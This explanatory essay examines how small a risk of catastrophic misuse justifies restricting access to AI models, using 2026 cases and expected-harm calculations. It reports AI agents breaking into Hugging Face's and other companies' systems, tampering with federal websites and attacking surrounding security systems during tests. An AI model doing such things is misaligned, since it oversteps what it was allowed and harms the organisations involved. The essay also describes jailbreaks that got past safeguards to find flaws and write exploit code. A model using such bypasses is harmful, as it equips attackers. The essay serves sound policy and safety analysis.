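# How Small a Risk of Catastrophic Misuse Justifies Restricting Public Access to an AI Model

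## What is being restricted, and what counts as a threshold?

Companies that build large AI models decide who may use each new model and on what terms. Suppose one of them has built a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nearly everyone who wants the model would use it to write and repair programs, but the company's security staff think there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would let criminals break into bank accounts on a large scale. The company has to decide whether to give the public access.

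Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long put numbers on the risk they will accept. AI companies had not done so when Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung looked for clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that developers would tolerate, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure providers, because of what attackers might do with it.

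The bank question is hard to answer as it stands because "get the model" and "a 1 in 1,000 chance" can each mean several different things.

### Misuse, uplift and safeguards

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, as when a thief uses one to steal from a bank. A model that wipes a bank's records by mistake during legitimate work also causes harm, but nobody has misused it, and keeping criminals from using it would not prevent such accidents.

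Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what the attacker could do without it. A thief who would have emptied the same bank accounts with stolen passwords and ordinary hacking tools gets no uplift, even if he also used the model. A model can provide uplift by making an already possible attack easier or cheaper. When Anthropic launched two successors to Mythos Preview in June 2026, it warned that models of this class make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, which matters a good deal if expense and effort deter most criminals. It also noted that the same request can be useful from a security professional and dangerous from an attacker. A bank's engineers look for the same flaws as a thief, so a developer cannot simply remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one.

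Safeguards are measures that make a released model harder to misuse, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. Claude Fable 5, the publicly available model of the June pair, combines several of these. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request, and a weaker model answers any that they flag as being about hacking, biology or chemistry. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that its staff can spot attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests.

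Determined users look for "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing or arranging requests that get past a model's safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a jailbreak that worked universally, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing window. Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Safeguards therefore lower the probability of misuse but don't reduce it to zero.

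They also get in the way of honest users. Anthropic said it had set Fable 5's classifiers to err on the side of caution, and they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes over harmless requests. Version 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The new version still blocks penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission.

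### Levels of access

Companies often restrict access to a model rather than the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, uses a finer scale of seven levels, from a model that nobody outside the company can access to one whose every component anyone can download. Four arrangements matter most for the bank case.

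**No release** means the model stays on the company's machines and only staff use it. The company can watch all use and stop it at will. Outsiders get no benefit, and the remaining danger of misuse comes from insiders and from theft of the model. As Brammer notes, publishing a technical paper can still prove that a capability is possible and make it easier to copy, mostly for people skilled enough to apply the method but not to have discovered it themselves.

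Under **trusted access**, only vetted users get the model, or get it with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a programme for thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams. The top tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less often and can reverse-engineer compiled software without its source code. The company relies more on vetting users than on blocking requests, and it can withdraw access from one user at a time. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members who did not secure their accounts with a physical key would drop back to ordinary access from September 2026. OpenAI warned that it might limit the permissive models where it cannot see what users are doing, for instance where a customer's contract forbids it to store any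 data or where the customer uses the model through another company's platform.

**A public service with safeguards.** Anyone can sign up, but the model runs on the developer's servers and users receive only its answers. The developer can log requests, cap how many a user sends, close accounts, add new filters quickly, and shut down the whole service. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 within weeks of launching it, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned with a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. But the developer cannot recall answers users have already received, so closing the bank thief's account does not take away any working attack code he already has.

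In an **open-weights** release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, or "weights", and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer can no longer see what people ask or take the copies back. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes models on users' own hardware as hard or impossible to monitor. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. *Beyond the binary* (Centre for Future Generations) makes this point in arguing that nobody can contain such models after release.

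Even when a model's weights are public, some people can run it more easily than others. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, cost at least $200,000, although users can rent computing power and smaller models run on a personal computer. Cost does little to stop a gang that expects to steal millions.

A developer can also try to vet users before letting them download a model. Meta did this in February 2023 with LLaMA, an earlier model that it offered to researchers case by case, and the weights leaked online a week after it began taking requests. Wrongly approving one person to download a model can amount to releasing it publicly, while the same mistake with a hosted model gives access only to that person.

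### What the 1 in 1,000 refers to

The security staff's probability of 1 in 1,000 could be the chance that any one attempt to rob a bank with the model's help succeeds. If criminals then make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Or the figure could be the chance that the model ever enables a large theft, in which case it already accounts for however many people try.

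They might also be unsure about the model itself. Perhaps nobody knows whether it can beat a modern bank's defences, and they put the probability that it can at 1 in 1,000. The attempts would then succeed or fail together. Ten thousand attempts would hardly raise the probability of a successful attack above 1 in 1,000, but if attacks did succeed, they would succeed at many banks at once.

Test results for safeguards have the same ambiguity. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 7% per attempt, so the same safeguard could be described as stopping 93% of attacks or as failing half the time.

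The definition of the event must also specify its size, because "criminals getting into bank accounts" covers both a break-in at one account and the theft of $100 million. It must specify what the event includes, too, because a developer can make any risk look small by dividing it into parts and assessing each one separately. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, where the regulator once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A company that assessed bank accounts, payroll systems and brokerages one by one could pass every test and still carry three times the risk it thought it had accepted.

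A threshold also needs a time period. Aviation counts risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. A 1 in 1,000 chance each month comes to about 1.2% over a year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but they note that this period would exclude an attack by a group that needs several years to build a biological weapon.

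Criminals also rob banks without AI, so any risk figure needs a baseline. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that baseline. Koessler and colleagues favour this measure for harms that already occur, and want the increase given in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The baseline could be a world without AI, today's world with every rival's model in it, or next year's world with the models that rivals are expected to release. The last baseline would let each company excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects of the others. Using today's world also has a weakness, because ten releases in a row can each add little risk while the total rises a lot.

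"A small risk of bank fraud" is too vague to dispute usefully. A usable version of the staff's claim would be specific enough to disagree with, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance that, within twelve months of release, criminals will use the model to steal more than $100 million that they could not have stolen with the tools already available.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is the probability and severity of harm beyond which a risk is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. If the damage is set at $100 million and the permitted rise at 0.1 percentage points a year, the imaginary bank model is exactly at the limit.

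A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or restrictions once a model reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a level called "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI placed GPT-5.4 at that level and released it with additional safeguards.

Capability thresholds are popular because testers can check them. Testers can count the flaws a model exploits in a piece of software, but they cannot count thefts that have not happened yet. However, capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many criminals want to attack the bank, whether they can get access to the model, and how good the bank's defences are. A company that ignores these factors may set its capability threshold too strictly. A risk threshold addresses the harm directly, but it relies on risk estimates that are still poor and that a company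 eager to launch has every reason to understate.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and makes that level its capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions rest mainly on the capability threshold, and the risk threshold justifies where it is set. This seems sensible, but working out the capability level requires the same shaky estimates, so the company still has to guess, though earlier and under less pressure.

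The public may still get some access to a model that crosses a threshold. Ordinarily, the company adds safeguards, estimates the risk again, and goes ahead if the new estimate is under the limit. A threshold can also require the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. A threshold for withholding a model is separate and more drastic, and it has to refer to the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI took this approach in April 2026, when it judged its safeguards good enough for broad release of its current models but limited the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users.

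Anthropic's models show why the decision to restrict a model depends on its safeguards as well as its capability. In under three months, the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient for Mythos Preview to releasing a public model of the same class (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). By Anthropic's account, the safeguards had become strong enough. The same model can therefore be acceptable as a hosted service but not as an open-weight release, where users can remove the safeguards.

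The early precedent for withholding a language model involved no numerical threshold. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. The company published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. Over nine months it released larger versions in stages, to give itself and others time to look for misuse, and weighed factors such as ease of use, demand for the model and how soon others could build an equivalent. In November it published the full model, including the weights. By then other developers had released bigger models, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce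 propaganda. This record is about equally consistent with a danger that the staged release delayed and a danger that was never large.

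## What happened when powerful models were held back in 2026?

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could cite things the model had already done, whereas OpenAI had held back GPT-2 seven years earlier because of what people might do with it.

### April: Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, would get access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the public did not.

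In the preceding weeks Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of "zero-days", flaws that a program's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

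Anthropic's main argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that the owners of important software needed time to make repairs before other developers reached the same level. It expected that to happen before long, and it expected some of those developers to be less careful. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release similarly capable models once it had safeguards that could catch their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards on a weaker model first.

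The announcement gives no probability of a major attack and sets no limit on acceptable losses. It estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, but not how much a public Mythos Preview would add. In effect, Anthropic applied a conditional capability threshold. If a model can break into the most important software and the safeguards can't reliably stop criminals from using it to do so, only defenders get access. Under that rule, the imaginary bank model stays private whether the chance of a large theft is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

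US officials took the danger to banks seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held an unscheduled meeting in April with the heads of major Wall Street banks because of Anthropic's new model, according to the Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account*. On 3 May a Fox News interviewer asked Bessent whether Americans should worry about people using AI to hack their bank accounts. "You should," he answered. *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks* (Penley, 2026) quotes him describing "a step change in the power of one large language model" and predicting the same from other companies. The warning gave the public no idea how much to worry, since "you should" could apply to a 1 in 10 chance or a 1 in 1,000 chance.

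There was a reasonable case that all this overstated the danger. Anthropic built the model, tested it and chose which results to publish, and a company that sells AI could benefit from a reputation for alarming ability. Finding a software flaw is also only one step in robbing a bank. A thief who can crash an OpenBSD machine still has to get into the payment system, move the money and cash it out before the bank reverses the transfers.

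Later evidence weakened the doubts about the model's ability. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Outside organisations did much of the searching, in software they knew well. The doubts about harm are harder to settle, because nobody knows how many of these flaws criminals would have found and used.

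The May figures also showed that defenders could now find flaws faster than they could verify, disclose and patch them. This was a weakness in the plan, because a head start protects a bank only if somebody installs the patch before the head start ends. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the group.

OpenAI left GPT-5.4 open to the public with safeguards, and in April limited only the more permissive variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users. Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, including for ordinary programming and research. The two companies may have had the same tolerance for risk but models with different capabilities, since Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model to date on a range of coding tests. Neither company has stated a risk threshold, so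 outsiders cannot tell whether their tolerance for risk differed.

### June: the government has Fable 5 withdrawn

Nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough for a public release. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch, and had made Fable 5's classifiers more cautious than those of any earlier model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 came out on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5 for trusted partners.

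Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

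Officials cited national security in the letter but gave no specifics. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic argued that the bypass added no marginal risk because attackers could already do the same things with other tools. It reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same problems, and that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others can easily check the claim, and both Amazon and the government took part in reviewing the evidence.

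The larger disagreement was over the standard for recalling a model. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. By Anthropic's account, the government was asking for safeguards that nobody can get around. Probably no developer can supply these at present, as Anthropic had warned when it launched Fable 5. A risk threshold of zero means withholding every model, whatever its benefits, and treats a trivial bypass the same as a catastrophic one.

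A more sympathetic reading is that officials had learned that somebody got past the safeguards within days, and could not be sure that the next person wouldn't get much further. A minor bypass is some evidence that a serious one exists. But testers inside and outside the company, including the government's own, had already spent thousands of hours looking for a universal bypass without finding one, and that should count for more than a single narrow result. A stop of a day or two to check the report would have been easy to defend, but this one lasted until 1 July.

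The order is also hard to treat purely as a judgement about risk, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) placed it within "a bitter four-month standoff" between the administration and Anthropic. The government may have applied a stricter standard to Anthropic than it would have to another company.

The government restored access in stages, letting Anthropic bring Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with the company. The classifier that Anthropic added to block the reported technique also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards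 and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

The government eventually accepted a filter that stopped one known technique almost every time, with no guarantee about unknown ones. This means it was not requiring zero risk on 30 June, whatever standard it had in mind on 12 June.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft rates bypasses by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily someone could get hold of them. The Amazon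 technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. If the scale had been in use in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the technique's severity using the same criteria.

### August: OpenAI pauses Astra

OpenAI also held back a model in August, only partly because of the risk of misuse. In July one of its agents, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Rozen reported for Reuters that OpenAI said the agent had gone rogue. Two weeks later Rozen and Alper reported that Anthropic had found some of its own models hacking into three companies' systems. No criminal was directing these models, so vetting users more carefully would not have prevented the break-ins.

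On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Critical is above "high", the level GPT-5.4 had reached. A model qualifies as critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when told only the goal.

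OpenAI mainly stopped internal work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Meanwhile, the company cut its training systems off from the internet more thoroughly and set up automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is substantial given that the company had not yet confirmed the capability it was guarding against.

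OpenAI slowed down because it couldn't show that its model was below the threshold. In that respect, its standard was stricter than Anthropic's in April, when Anthropic restricted a model that had demonstrably found thousands of flaws.

By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials run by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

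OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company had decided that its new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it gave no figure for "sufficiently". Its most relevant evidence on misuse comes from attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed about a fifth as often. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once, and would then have to get past the classifiers and account monitoring. On the other danger, OpenAI tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was too hard. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

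OpenAI gave businesses access to Astra before the general public so that they could deal with weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced security abilities. The commercial launch came 27 days after OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement. The delay was short, but it led to specific changes that the company could measure. The June withdrawal of Fable 5, by contrast, mostly led to a filter against one technique that had given attackers nothing new.

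### Harm since the wider releases

Several of the best-publicised incidents since the summer involved agents that no one had instructed to do harm. Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents had tampered with the websites of three federal agencies, and that the company didn't find out until much later. Restricting public access is a poor remedy for this kind of failure, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during the developer's own testing.

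The reports about bank accounts sound closer to what Bessent had warned of. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major US banks were detecting unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally let them in by giving an assistant their login details, which breaks most banks' rules but is not theft. Some agents also appeared to do things their users had not asked for, and one bank executive admitted having trouble telling authorised agents from rogue ones. Morgan Stanley, which blocks outside agents, said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms. Unauthorised agents are a real security problem, because a bank that can't tell a customer's assistant from an intruder will also struggle to spot a criminal's agent. But these reports are not evidence that criminals have used a restricted or newly released model to empty accounts.

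In November, Microsoft's services went down for about a day, the aviation regulator halted flights nationwide for more than four hours, and Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he believed "SI", the administration's term for superintelligence, was behind these failures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). The next day, Mullin and the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that the outages appeared unrelated. The director attributed them to maintenance and technical changes and ruled out a coordinated attack (Backus, 2026, *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come*).

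The two accounts may both be partly right. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) relays a report, from three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to fix weaknesses AI models had found. If that is true, defenders caused the damage by making repairs in a hurry, and some of the harm should be counted against programmes like Glasswing, though leaving the flaws for attackers to find could easily have done more harm.

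None of these incidents is a clear case of misuse, but that doesn't show that misuse has been rare. Thieves don't reveal which model they used, and a bank that loses money may never learn whether AI helped them. The companies' usage records are probably the best evidence, but outsiders can't inspect them freely.

We could learn little about a small risk even from a complete record with no catastrophe in it. Suppose the wider releases had created a 10% chance per year of an enormous bank theft, a hundred times the imaginary security staff's figure. There would still have been about a 96% chance of no such theft in the five months between Fable 5's return and early December. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, that chance would have been more than 99.9%. Quiet months therefore barely help to distinguish a risk most people would accept from one most would find alarming. They are more informative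 about frequent, smaller crimes, which should already be showing up if the safeguards were failing badly.

### The encryption findings

The latest case concerns models that the public still cannot use. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal version of Claude had found the results. False rumours had spread beforehand that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper described a new line of attack on the standards, but that it would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers supported the standards' security.

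A more serious disclosure followed within days, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. It said that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) confirms that these weaknesses are unrelated to the November papers. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Government notices three days earlier had differed on the threat. In one, three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while in another, the NSA alone described "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*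 (2026).

This is a better reason to hold a model back than anything that happened in June. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so software patches like those Glasswing's partners install won't remove them, and organisations have to switch to different encryption. If the models were public before that switch, others could use them to look for the same weaknesses. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, however, because the two companies haven't said which algorithms are affected, and only they and the officials they consult know the details.

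Secrecy may not delay others for long either. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, but American and British authorities have set a target of the start of 2031 for the general move. Withholding models to protect the slowest banks and hospitals could therefore mean withholding them for four years, compared with the nine-week head start that defenders had with Mythos Preview.

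## When does a small probability add up to a large expected harm?

Whether and for how long to withhold a model depends partly on how much harm a public release would do on average. This average, called the expected harm, is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its size and adding up the results. A 1 in 1,000 chance of harm can mean an expected harm too small to matter or one large enough to justify a burdensome restriction, depending on how severe the harm is. The numbers below for an imaginary bank model are illustrative.

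### Two readings of 0.1%

Suppose each attempt to rob an account with the model's help has a 0.1% chance of success, and criminals make 10,000 attempts. They should succeed about ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance of success per attempt and N is the number of attempts. In this example, that chance is more than 99.99%.

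Somebody will almost certainly lose money, but not very much. At $20,000 a theft, the expected loss from ten thefts is $200,000. The $20,000 figure is realistic for ordinary cybercrime, since the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives an average loss of $20,699 over about a million complaints. Losses from account takeovers were higher, at roughly $76,500 per complaint, which would bring the total for ten thefts to $765,000.

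Suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance that the model ever enables a $50 billion attack on the banking system. The expected loss is $50 million, 250 times as much as in the first case, even though the thefts are nearly certain to happen and the attack probably never will.

Small thefts can add up to a large expected loss if there are enough attempts. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of stealing $20,000, it would take 2.5 million attempts to reach an expected loss of $50 million. That is too many for a gang working by hand, but perhaps not for one running AI agents. Yong (2026) concludes in *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, that the newest models reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack. A model could therefore increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds.

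*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) allows for both effects. For each type of attack, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without the model. If criminals would have made 4,000 attempts without the model, each with a 0.05% chance of success, they would have succeeded twice, so the model accounts for only eight of the ten thefts.

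A thief has to complete several steps in a row, so his probability of success is the product of his chances at each step. Suppose he has a 10% chance of getting into the bank's network, then a 10% chance of reaching the payment system, then a 10% chance of moving the money out before anyone stops him. His overall chance is 0.1%. A model that doubles his chances at every step raises this to 0.8%, while one that helps only with the break-in raises it to 0.2%. This is why banks worry more about a model that can carry out a whole robbery than one that only finds software flaws.

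A yearly total also differs from the size of a single event. Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly totals with the $1 billion of damage that California's AI safety law, SB 53, treats as catastrophic, but they acknowledge that the law counts damage from one incident. Fifty thousand thefts of $20,000 each would also cost $1 billion, but each would fall far below that threshold. The $50 billion attack would cause fifty times the threshold amount, although its expected harm is only a twentieth of the thefts' total.

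### The break-even probability

Restricting a model has a cost too, mainly the benefits that honest users lose. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, compare costs and benefits without first having to settle how likely an attack is. Let p be the probability of the harm if there is no restriction, H the size of the harm, a the share of the risk that the restriction removes, and C what the restriction costs. The net benefit is then

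p × a × H − C

and it is zero when

p = C / (a × H).

This is the break-even probability. If the true probability is higher, the restriction prevents more expected harm than it costs.

Stewart and Mueller applied the method to hijackers crashing an airliner into a building, which they assumed would cause $50 billion in losses. Fitting a second barrier in front of every US cockpit door would cost $13.5 million a year and cut the risk by about 5 percentage points. It would pay for itself if the chance of an attack that would otherwise succeed were above about 0.5% a year. Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and cut the risk by about 1 point, so they would pay for themselves only if there were more than two such attacks a year. The break-even rate for marshals is over 400 times the rate for barriers, even though the attack is the same, so how small a risk is worth acting on depends heavily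 on the remedy's cost and effectiveness.

Suppose the bank model has a useful life of one year before something better replaces it, and restricting access for that year costs $200 million. Suppose also that the restriction removes only half the risk, because some attackers would steal the model, get past the vetting or use a different model. Both the cost and the risk reduction are harder to estimate for real restrictions. For an attack that causes $50 billion of damage, the break-even probability is $200 million / (0.5 × $50 billion), or 0.8%. The security staff's estimate of 0.1% is well below that, and the restriction would prevent only $25 million of expected harm. If the attack would instead cause $1 trillion of damage, perhaps by stopping payments across several countries for weeks, the break-even probability falls to 0.04%. A 0.1% probability would then justify the restriction, which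 would prevent $500 million of expected harm.

With the cost kept at $200 million, the break-even probability varies as follows:

| Harm from the attack | Restriction removes 10% of the risk | Removes 50% | Removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never breaks even | 40% | 22% |
| $50 billion | 4% | 0.8% | 0.44% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.022% |

A risk of 0.1% justifies the restriction only in the bottom row, and only if the restriction removes at least a fifth of the risk. In the $50 billion case, even a perfect restriction would cost more than the expected harm of $50 million. A cheaper restriction could still be worthwhile. If the company could remove the same half of the risk for $10 million by limiting only the model's hacking abilities to vetted users, the break-even probability for a $50 billion attack would drop to 0.04%.

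Break-even calculations have often been unfavorable to security measures. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* estimates that the increase in US security spending would have to stop 167 attacks a year, each costing $1 billion, to be worthwhile. It argues that officials picture the worst case without multiplying its harm by its probability. People deciding whether to restrict access to AI models could easily make the same mistake.

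A low break-even probability does not show that a restriction will work. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) examines a proposed rule on the documents that travellers must show at US land borders. It finds that the rule would have to reduce expected terrorism losses by 7% to 13% to cover its cost, or by twice as much if the underlying risk were half as large. LaTourrette and Willis write that the method shows "what a regulation needs to achieve, not what it actually will achieve". They also warn that attackers may switch to an easier target, which would move the risk without reducing it. A malicious user who loses access to one AI model may likewise switch to another.

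### What the multiplication leaves out

**Failures that happen together.** Ten thousand attempts are independent only if they can fail for different reasons. Walsh's *Why the world's banks are worried about Anthropic's latest AI model* points out that banks run many decades-old systems that may be especially vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks. Many banks also buy services from the same few suppliers. In August 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, warned about "highly concentrated third-party service providers", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

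Suppose all 10,000 attempts depend on a single flaw in shared software, and there is a 0.1% chance that the flaw exists. The expected number of thefts is still ten, and the expected loss, at $20,000 each, is still $200,000. But now there is a 99.9% chance of no thefts and a 0.1% chance of 10,000 at once, costing $200 million. The usual figure of $20,000 per theft is probably too low in that case, because customers who weren't robbed may also rush to withdraw their money. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms".

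Safeguards can fail together. Stewart and Mueller assume that each of eleven checks before boarding has a 10% chance of catching a hijacker, which gives a 69% chance that at least one of them does. They caution that the checks may not be independent. If a hijacker who fooled one check would fool them all, the chance of catching him would be only 10%. Three AI safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would let through 0.1% if they failed independently, but 10% if any jailbreak that defeated one defeated all three. A company that wrongly assumed independence could therefore underestimate the share of attacks that get through by a factor of 100, even if it had judged each safeguard correctly.

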